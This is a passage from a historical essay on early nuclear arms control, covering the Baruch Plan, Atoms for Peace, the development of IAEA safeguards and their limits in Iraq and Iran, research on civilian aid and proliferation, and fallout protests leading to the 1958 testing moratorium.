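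The consultants were vaguer still about the transition. The Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials, then production plants, and only at the end explosives. The United States would release its information in matching steps. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The committee also pointed out that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority started work. The United States would decide later when to stop.

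### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American case to the United Nations commission. His speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), opened with a choice "between the quick and the dead". Baruch kept the Authority, the division between dangerous and safe work, and the idea of spreading the plants around the world.

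Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, so a great power that broke the agreement could protect itself. Baruch wanted no veto in such cases. He argued that the time between a violation and a finished bomb would be too short for long debate. He also raised the possibility of trying individual offenders on the principles used at Nuremberg.

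Baruch also specified when the United States would give up its bombs, which the consultants had left open. It would stop making them and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. He was less strict than the consultants about ownership, calling for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as a shift of mining and refining to private industry, and describe his changes overall as more hawkish and business-friendly.

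They also argue that the order of the stages gave the United States a hidden veto. The Soviet Union would have had to let outsiders survey its uranium at the start, while the Americans gave up little and could abandon the process halfway through. This is a fair description, but Barnard and colleagues had put the ore survey first before Baruch did, and had accepted that American bomb production might continue for some time. The consultants had left this imbalance open to negotiation, and Baruch made it a condition.

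American newspapers mostly approved of the speech, but according to *Time*'s *Faces to the Sun*, delegates who applauded it in public called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private.

### Gromyko's reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of the American plan. Governments would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy existing stocks within three months. Within six months they would pass their own laws to punish violators. The N.Z. Press Association's news report from the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, says he also wanted one committee to organise the exchange of scientific information and another to study how to prevent misuse. He insisted on keeping the veto.

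Only the United States had any atomic weapons to destroy, and Gromyko had proposed no way to check what other countries did afterwards. When he defended letting each state punish its own offenders, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed (*Soviet's Proposal*, a July newspaper report, Papers Past).

The Soviet position softened that autumn. The historian David Holloway traces the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, an introduction to papers from Stalin's personal files. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On 7 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin approved the proposal two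 days later. Gromyko later accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote. But the Soviet government never agreed to international ownership of its plants, or to giving up its veto over punishment.

On 30 December 1946, the commission voted 10–0 for a report based on Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In the same session, Gromyko asked the commission to go through the American proposals item by item and to start work on his own convention banning the bomb. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, published in the New York Herald Tribune the next morning, Kihss (1946) called the vote a triumph for the American plan and wrote, too hopefully, that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. The report then went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could stop it. The talks went on until the commission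 reported an impasse in May 1948.

### Why it failed

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway sees no evidence in the cables that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement was possible, or even that they wanted one. He argues that they wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly, and that a coherent counter-proposal helped them do so. He quotes Gromyko, who said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. This is one man's recollection, but he was there. If Gromyko was right, Stalin's determination was partly a response to what he expected from Washington.

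His expectation was correct. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of the US Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the staged handover. American armies were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and Washington saw the bomb as a counterweight. Soviet diplomats correctly objected that the plan delayed abolishing the bomb until a long series of conditions had been met. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of how writers on AI use such precedents, summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

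Baruch's demand to abolish the veto probably mattered less than the attention it received would suggest. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the veto had almost no strategic value, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, and a Security Council vote would not decide whether war happened. Baruch lost a great deal of goodwill by insisting on the demand. But even without it, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to surveyors and hand over its new plants while the Americans kept their bombs.

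Secrecy made agreement harder for both sides. The Soviet government treated the location of its mines and factories as a military secret, so a geological survey by foreigners would have exposed those secrets before it received anything in return. The Americans were asking other governments to trust an open international agency while Congress tightened secrecy at home. But secrecy probably did not decide the outcome, since Soviet spies had already obtained much of what the Americans were offering to disclose.

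American domestic politics shaped the plan's terms, and any treaty would have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch changed the consultants' work partly because he did not want to be just their messenger, and partly to protect private industry and limit the risk to the United States. They also cite the historian Shane Maddock, who believes that Baruch intended the plan as propaganda from the beginning. By the time Baruch presented it, Canada had exposed a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops had overstayed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech.

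Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. They think the American administration had given up hope by mid-1946 and that both governments then negotiated mainly for propaganda. They also believe that the Acheson–Lilienthal Report was written in the sincere expectation that its plan would work, and that the shock of the bomb and the war made officials take seriously a proposal they would normally have dismissed.

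The evidence supports their verdict on 1946. An American offer to disarm first might have tested Stalin's intentions, but no American government was likely to make one, and Stalin would have had a strong reason to continue his programme in secret if it had. He might have been less committed to building a bomb if he had been approached earlier, as Bohr had wanted, because the crash programme began only after Hiroshima. But Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943.

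### Uranium, Britain and the policy of denial

While American diplomats proposed that countries share the world's uranium, other officials were trying to buy all of it, an effort Groves had begun during the war. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to acquire uranium and thorium outside their own territories. That September, Belgium gave the two governments first claim on uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, the richest then known. By the end of the war the Trust controlled nearly all the high-grade ore being mined outside the Soviet Union.

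This was a national version of what the Authority was meant to do, and for a time Groves thought it might work. He expected a shortage of good ore to hold the Soviet Union back, which is one reason for his twenty-year forecast. The Soviet Union was short of ore in 1945, but its teams searching occupied Germany found more than a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which the physicist Yulii Khariton later said had saved about a year. It then opened or expanded mines in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Central Asia, and used ore that Groves had thought too poor for anyone to use. The purchases probably delayed the first Soviet reactors by months rather than decades.

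The United States also withheld atomic information from Britain, its wartime ally. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised in their Hyde Park note of September 1944 that their countries would keep working together on atomic energy after the war. Very few members knew about the promise when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946. The act banned exchanges of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The talks at the United Nations failed, so Congress never made that declaration, and Britain remained shut out.

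British ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before Truman signed the act. When a small group of them decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

Britain had bargaining power because it was entitled to half of the Congo's uranium ore. In January 1948 it let the Americans have the supply for the next two years and gave up its wartime right to be consulted before they used the bomb. In return it received limited technical information, but none about weapons. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

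### The Soviet test

The United States had fewer than twenty atomic bombs in 1947 and more than a hundred in 1949, according to figures that Zaidi and Dafoe cite. Officials in Washington still thought they had time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most likely.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. Its designers had copied the Nagasaki bomb, using information from spies at Los Alamos. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris over the Pacific a few days later, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. The Soviet test ended a four-year American monopoly that Baruch had offered to give up in stages.

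## 1953–1972: Atoms for Peace and the first nuclear inspections

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 still banned most American nuclear cooperation with other countries, although by 1953 it had little left to protect. Britain had tested a bomb, and Canada was running a large research reactor. Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the Manhattan Project, had built a reactor together at Kjeller, near Oslo, and shown that they could produce plutonium. American companies feared losing reactor sales to British and Canadian competitors.

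On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly a new international agency to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. His policy, Atoms for Peace, replaced the earlier policy of denying other countries nuclear technology. They could now have it if they promised not to use it for weapons and, under the American agreements, accepted checks.

### Why Eisenhower gave up on denial

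Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) traces the speech to a panel under Oppenheimer that advised the government on the arms race. Fischer had helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there until 1981. The panel feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy a hundred American industrial centres, and urged the president to tell the public. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded what Washington took for a hydrogen bomb. The first drafts of the speech were so bleak that the White House wanted to add something hopeful. In September Eisenhower came up with the idea of a common pool of fissile material.

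The nuclear powers would each give uranium and fissile material from their own stocks to the agency, which would guard it and allot it to hospitals, farms and power stations around the world. This material would no longer be available for bombs, and Eisenhower hoped that over many years the two big stockpiles would shrink until neither side could destroy the other in a single attack.

Eisenhower also gave a reason for abandoning secrecy. In his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), he said the knowledge that several nations now had would "eventually be shared by others--possibly all others". He said one advantage of his plan was that it could start without a worldwide system of inspection, the subject on which the Baruch Plan had stalled. This made it easier to open talks with Moscow, but it also put off the question of how to verify that countries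 were keeping their promises.

Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov protested to US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the plan would spread stocks of weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, had to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed than he was. Smith recalled that when Soviet diplomats asked how the United States meant to prevent the spread of this material, the best answer was that "ways could be found".

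Fischer defends the policy by arguing that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that only the United States was willing to take the lead in attaching conditions to it. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, argues that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, draw attention away from weapons and shape the new order himself. The American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, which fits her account better than it fits the talk of disarmament.

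### Reactors in exchange for promises

Congress rewrote the 1946 law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The government could now supply reactors and fuel to a country that signed an agreement for cooperation. The partner promised to use them peacefully and accepted American safeguards. Under most of the agreements, the new agency was expected to take over the safeguards later. Turkey signed the first agreement under the new act in May 1955, and by the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries.

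The Soviet Union had similar agreements with 26 countries by 1968. It sent no inspectors, but its clients had to return their used fuel and the plutonium in it. The two governments were competing for friends in Asia and elsewhere, and Senator John Pastore warned that if Moscow got there first "we shall have lost the battle". This competition made it hard for either to set strict terms.

In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference on atomic energy in Geneva, with about 1,500 delegates and more than 1,000 papers. Soviet scientists met Western colleagues abroad for the first time since the war. Governments competed to declassify their research, and France published the chemistry of reprocessing, which had been closely guarded. After Geneva, only enrichment and bomb design remained secret, so secrecy no longer kept countries from learning how to produce plutonium for weapons.

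Expectations for nuclear energy were extravagant. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided at the Geneva conference, predicted controlled fusion within two decades. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already promised electricity "too cheap to meter". These hopes gave the American offer its value, since a government would accept foreign inspectors only if it thought the reactor was worth having.

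American officials privately doubted that the checks would work. By 1956 they recognised that promoting nuclear energy conflicted with controlling it. They considered adding gamma-ray emitters to nuclear material so that it would be easier to track, but this proved impractical. A task force estimated that monitoring one medium-sized chemical plant would take 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should drop Atoms for Peace, but decided against it because less careful suppliers would then take over the market.

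### An agency without a bank

The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss Eisenhower's agency until governments had renounced nuclear weapons. The Americans decided to proceed without the Soviets, and since there was little point in a pool supplied only by the West, they began to describe the agency as a clearing house for requests. In July 1955 the Soviet Union joined the talks and promised 50 kg of uranium-235. The United States later pledged 5,000 kg and Britain 20 kg.

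The bank never opened. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply other countries directly, so that it could choose the recipients and keep the material away from Soviet allies. Most buyers also found it simpler to deal with the manufacturer. Within a decade both superpowers had so much highly enriched uranium that drawing down their stocks through an agency was no longer realistic. Fischer calls the agency "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for almost forty years.

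This left the IAEA with only promotion and inspection. Its statute, which came into force in July 1957, gave inspectors access at all times to all relevant places, data and people, but only for projects the agency had supplied or that governments had asked it to inspect. Joining the agency committed a government only to paying its share of the costs. A state could therefore sit on the governing board and sell reactors abroad without ever being inspected.

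India led the opposition to anything stronger. Bhabha objected to a clause letting the agency demand custody of surplus plutonium, which he said would put his country's programme in the hands of "23 gentlemen in Vienna". He also argued that if safeguards followed nuclear material through every later use, a country that once accepted help would never be free of them. Several developing countries compared the rules to colonialism. France was also lukewarm because it resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb.

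A small amendment from Thailand let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Some delegates thought this naive, because they could not imagine a government inviting inspectors. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting the whole nuclear programmes of states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The first inspections

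The agency came close to having no inspectors. In 1958 the United States signed a cooperation agreement with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European countries, and let Euratom inspect its own members. Sterling Cole, a former congressman and the agency's first Director General, protested to Eisenhower. The American governor on the agency's board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The US government cared more about binding West Germany to its neighbours than about the agency's role.

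The agency also lost Soviet support because of the agreement. Moscow distrusted West Germany's nuclear industry more than any other, and it now had no prospect of international inspectors there. It sided with India, and in June 1958 the two countries tried to stop the agency from setting up a safeguards division. The board voted them down by 17 to 6.

Japan volunteered to go first, asking the agency to safeguard a research reactor, JRR-3, and its Canadian uranium fuel. The board argued for several days before approving the terms in January 1959. To avoid repeating this for every reactor, the board adopted general rules in January 1961 for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which were mostly research reactors.

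These rules were cautious because governments worried about spies in their most advanced laboratories. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of an inspection and name the inspectors. The host government could reject any of them, choose their route into the country, and send its own officials along. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power.

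In June 1963 the Soviet Union began to support safeguards. Its representative, Vassily Emelyanov, told a surprised board that his country had always regarded them as the agency's most important task. Relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had just quarrelled with China, whose bomb designers it had trained. Fischer thinks the main reason was again West Germany, which stronger international safeguards might one day cover.

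With both superpowers in favour, the agency quickly extended its rules. A new system in 1965 covered reactors of any size, and additions in 1966 and 1968 covered reprocessing and fuel fabrication plants. The United States began to hand its own inspections over to the agency. Nearly all of its partners objected, because they knew the American inspectors and did not want strangers who might come from hostile countries, but they needed American fuel and gave way. By June 1970 the board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

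The 1965 rules covered only particular plants and shipments. A government could open one reactor to inspectors and run another nearby for its bomb programme without breaking them.

### From single plants to whole countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed this gap on paper by requiring its members without nuclear weapons to place all their peaceful nuclear material under agency safeguards. In June 1970 a committee open to every member of the agency met to decide how to carry out this requirement. It finished in March 1971, and the board approved the result as a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which is still the basis of inspections in most countries.

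Germany and its Euratom partners, along with Japan, had not yet ratified the treaty, and they wanted inspections to interfere as little as possible with their industries. They won several limits. Inspectors would check nuclear material, but not equipment as such. On routine visits they would go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance, and they would start from each state's own accounts of its material. Japan wanted the agency to check only that a state was operating its control system. The United States and the Soviet Union insisted that inspectors also take their own measurements, and they prevailed.

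Röhrlich observes that governments adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. This compromise allowed Germany and Japan to join, two of the countries that other governments most feared would build a bomb. But it also produced a system that checked a government's list of its nuclear material much more thoroughly than it looked for anything missing from the list. The agency could call for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it needed a reason to request one.

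### How the accounts work, and where they fail

Nuclear accounting works like a warehouse stock check. A plant is divided into zones called material balance areas, and its operator records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. From time to time, the operator measures the material present. The expected amount is the opening stock plus receipts minus shipments, and any difference between the expected and measured amounts is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors compare the records with the operator's reports and measure samples themselves.

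Inspectors can check some material without weighing it repeatedly. They can count fuel rods, put a tamper-evident seal on a container and later confirm that nobody has broken it, and use cameras to record whether anyone has moved fuel from a reactor or storage pond between visits.

The 1971 rules are meant to provide timely detection of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency defines a significant quantity, roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacture (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium). How quickly the agency aims to detect a diversion depends on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. The goal is about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in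 used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Large reprocessing plants make these aims hard to meet, because the plutonium moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid and every measurement has a small error. In 1967 the agency tested its methods at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, where ten inspectors followed ten tons of used fuel through the plant. Less than 0.3 per cent of the nuclear material was unaccounted for, which was a good result.

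If a much bigger plant separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the planned output of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, and measured its yearly balance with a standard error of 0.3 per cent, the error would be 24 kg. The accounts would often be out by more than a bomb's worth even if nobody took anything. To limit false alarms to one year in twenty, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below 1.65 times the error, or about 40 kg. They would then be 95 per cent sure of detecting a theft only if it were at least twice that size.

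| Standard error of the yearly balance | In plutonium | Loss detectable with 95 per cent confidence | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per cent | 24 kg | about 79 kg | about 10 |
| 1 per cent | 80 kg | about 263 kg | about 33 |

The second row uses the error that the agency has treated as the normal standard for reprocessing plants. Even with this better figure, a theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm about one time in ten, hardly more often than if nothing had been stolen.

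Taking stock every month helps. Each month's balance would cover about 667 kg, so an error of 0.3 per cent would be 2 kg, small enough to reveal the loss of one bomb's worth. But the operator would have to account for everything in the pipes twelve times a year. Some errors also repeat, such as those from an instrument that always reads slightly high, and they could mask the theft of small amounts over many months. Accounting alone therefore cannot protect such a plant, and the agency also depends on cameras, seals and inspectors who stay on site.

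### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. In June 1981 Israel bombed Tamuz 1, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start up. Israeli officials claimed that Iraq would have wrapped the core in natural uranium between inspections to make plutonium. Hans Gruemm, who ran the agency's safeguards department, replied that inspectors would have seen the hardware and had planned to visit every two weeks once France had delivered all the fuel. Fischer agrees that inspectors would have caught this, but accepts in hindsight that Iraq did plan to build a bomb.

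Both sides were arguing about the reactor that inspectors could see. It stood at one end of the Tuwaitha centre, and a high bank of earth hid much of the rest, where Iraq later carried out important parts of its weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers, and they found a large secret effort that included electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium by a method the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge.

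Iraq also considered using the material it had declared. Reports in 1995 described a wartime plan to wait for an inspection to end and then seize the French and Soviet uranium fuel for a single bomb. Fischer finds the plan implausible for several reasons, but it did expose a flaw in how the agency scheduled inspections. The agency based the frequency of its visits on the amount of material in each reactor, but a government in a hurry would use all the material in the country.

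In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that requires states that sign it to describe their whole nuclear industry, including mines, some research that uses no nuclear material and workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. This makes a secret plant much harder to hide, but signing is voluntary, and the protocol works only while a country lets inspectors in.

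### Iran after the strikes

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, but never ratified it. After that it kept only its basic treaty obligations. On 12 June 2025 it told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States later joined in. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

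Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that autumn, which Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, called progress in a November 2025 statement covered in Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but had no access to other facilities, according to the agency's November 2026 report, described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency could not conclude "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material".

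The main concern is uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In November 2025 Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reported the agency's estimate of 440.9 kg, out of a total enriched stock of 9,874.9 kg. This material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for a little over ten significant quantities if Iran enriched it further. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that the estimate is for 13 June 2025, so it does not show what Iran has now, and that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion.

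No one has inspected the Isfahan plant either. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, relays a Reuters report that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels that was among the targets in 2025, and satellites have photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels.

In September 1981, the agency told its board for the first time that it could not rule out diversion, at one power reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Now it cannot rule out diversion from Iran's entire declared stock, mainly because the war drove the inspectors out and Iran has since kept them away from most sites. Measurement error played little part.

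In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. When the council took up the matter in October, Russia and China voted against putting it on the agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They lost that vote, but either can veto any penalty, a power Baruch had wanted to remove in 1946. Iran's case had already divided the treaty's members in May, when their review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, Outlook India reported. Inspections elsewhere continue much as before. Grossi told the council that his inspectors had worked at more than 1,400 facilities the previous year and that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states.

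### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Atoms for Peace helped create the International Atomic Energy Agency and the practice of inspection. Hatz concludes in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* that it also sped up the spread of weapons in some cases. India is the usual example, because it made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Political scientists have studied whether such cases are typical.

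Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) studies more dangerous help, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants or bomb designs, and finds that recipients were more likely to get nuclear weapons.

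Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that the historical link between civilian nuclear programmes and weapons is overstated. He accepts that a civilian programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but says it also raises the risk of detection and sanctions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to because the three scholars measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, Kroenig counts transfers of sensitive technology, and Miller looks at countries with nuclear power programmes. A country can receive a research reactor, or even a reprocessing plant, without ever generating nuclear electricity. Miller's result therefore does little to undermine Kroenig's, and it conflicts most directly with Fuhrmann's broader claim that ordinary civilian help is dangerous.

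Fuhrmann's claim is also the harder one to prove. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign cooperation agreements, so the agreements may be a result of its ambition. Statistical controls for wealth and military rivalry reduce this problem, but the data rarely include private intentions. Only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, so a few decisions can shift the results. Even a large relative increase in risk may leave the risk low, and most of the 42 countries that had signed agreements with the United States by 1959 never built a bomb.

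Kroenig's claim has a clearer mechanism. In the 1970s West Germany sold Brazil an enrichment process that proved uneconomic. Fischer cites reports that Brazilian engineers nevertheless learned from it how to handle uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that most enrichment plants use, and applied the skill in a separate, uninspected centrifuge programme. Safeguards on the German technology could not have prevented this, because the engineers could use their experience anywhere.

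## 1954–1963: Fallout, public protest and the partial test ban

On 1 March 1954, three months after Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, code-named Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons (the equivalent of 15 million tons of TNT), although its planners had expected about 6. The bomb sat on a coral reef, so its fireball touched the ground. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*, the fireball vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, which fell back as radioactive ash. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb more than three times as powerful, but it produced much less fallout because its fireball never reached the surface.

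The ash fell on inhabited atolls, including Rongelap, 110 miles away, and the Americans waited two days before evacuating the people there. It also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the Lucky Dragon, 14 miles outside the danger zone the US Navy had marked out. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, gives the crew's exposure as 290 roentgens, compared with a limit of 3.9 for American nuclear workers. The US government had meant to keep the test quiet, but the boat reached port on 14 March with a sick crew. American specialists refused, for security reasons, to tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained, and the US embassy asked whether any of the fishermen listened to Communist radio. One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

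Japanese inspectors then found radioactive tuna. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi, quoted in the magazine Distillations, thinks Bravo made people realise that contamination could reach them through food, water and air. Few Americans had seen the bomb as a personal worry in 1946, but fallout gave them, and people in countries outside the Cold War, their own reason to object to tests. Within weeks of Bravo, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

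### The campaigners and their numbers

Scientists again organised early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a statement warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and Einstein signed it days before his death in April 1955. Russell released it in London that July with eleven signatures, including Frédéric Joliot's, who had refused Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939. The statement, known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, called for scientists to meet. In July 1957 twenty-two of them, including Szilard and three Soviet scientists, met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences stayed small and private, and were mainly useful for letting people who advised rival governments talk to each other.

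In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries, calling for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. Meanwhile, physicists at Göttingen and campaigners in Sweden opposed nuclear weapons for their own countries.

Mass organisations followed. In the United States, the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). It began in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement, signed by 48 prominent Americans, that called on all countries to stop testing at once. *Looking Back*, Wittner's article on Cousins, quotes the advertisement's argument that stopping tests would also give governments "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". By the next summer SANE had about 130 local chapters and 25,000 members.

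Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) started in February 1958. Its Easter marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew thousands of people in the first year and perhaps 100,000 to the closing rallies of the early 1960s. CND went further than SANE by calling for Britain to give up its own bomb whatever other countries did. The Labour Party's conference voted for this in 1960 but reversed the decision a year later. In November 1961 a new American group, Women Strike for Peace, claimed that 50,000 women had left their homes and jobs for a day of protest in about sixty cities. Most of these figures came from organisers and newspapers, so they are rough.

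### Measuring fallout in children's teeth

The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the American bombs, denied that the tests were harming anyone, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90. Explosions carry this radioactive substance into the stratosphere, and rain and snow slowly bring it down. It behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to cows to milk, and the body stores it in bones and teeth. Officials measured it in soil and food but had little information on how much children were absorbing.

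In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that scientists collect milk teeth to measure children's exposure to strontium from fallout. Milk teeth form mostly before birth and in the first year of life, so they hold a record of the strontium that mother and baby were taking in at that time. If the family knows the child's date and place of birth, a laboratory can date and locate the exposure. Children also lose these teeth naturally.

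A group of scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, took up the idea that December. According to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the time by the Committee for Nuclear Information, volunteers left forms in schools, libraries and drugstores, parents filled in the background details, and Washington University's dental school analysed the teeth with a federal grant of $197,454. One drive in spring 1960 brought in 10,000 teeth in a month. By the time the project ended in 1970, volunteers had collected about 300,000.

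Washington University's Becker Medical Library reports that strontium-90 levels rose and fell with the amount of nuclear testing, with a hundredfold rise between children born in 1945 and those born in 1965. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* gives a fiftyfold rise between births in 1950 and 1963. The survey measured exposure, not illness, and covered only one city, where levels were higher than in most other places studied. The best-known estimate of harm comes from a 2001 study by American government health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

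PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* says the survey reached President Kennedy through his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. That may well be true, but Wiesner could only have seen the smaller rise among children born in the early and middle 1950s. Children start losing their milk teeth at about six, so nobody could measure the fiftyfold rise in the teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade.

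### The moratorium of 1958

Eisenhower had considered pausing nuclear tests soon after Bravo. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954. But the Pentagon and Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to continue, and the president would not overrule them.

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Eisenhower was furious, but the offer put him in a difficult position. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reproduces documents from the American archives that record the private argument. Dulles asked his advisers that April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States",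 and worried about losing Japan, Germany and Britain as allies.

Officials also disagreed about which side a ban would help. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe thought it would preserve an American lead, while the Pentagon thought it would stop the weapons laboratories from finishing important work. In August 1958 Eisenhower sided with the State Department and offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested as fast as they could. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November, after the pause was due to start. Eisenhower did not resume testing in response. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years, but France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

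### Why the talks stuck on earthquakes

The pause in testing was meant to give negotiators in Geneva time to write a permanent ban on all tests. Aircraft and ground stations could pick up the debris from an explosion in the air, as the Americans had done with the first Soviet bomb. But an underground test might leave only a tremor much like a small earthquake.

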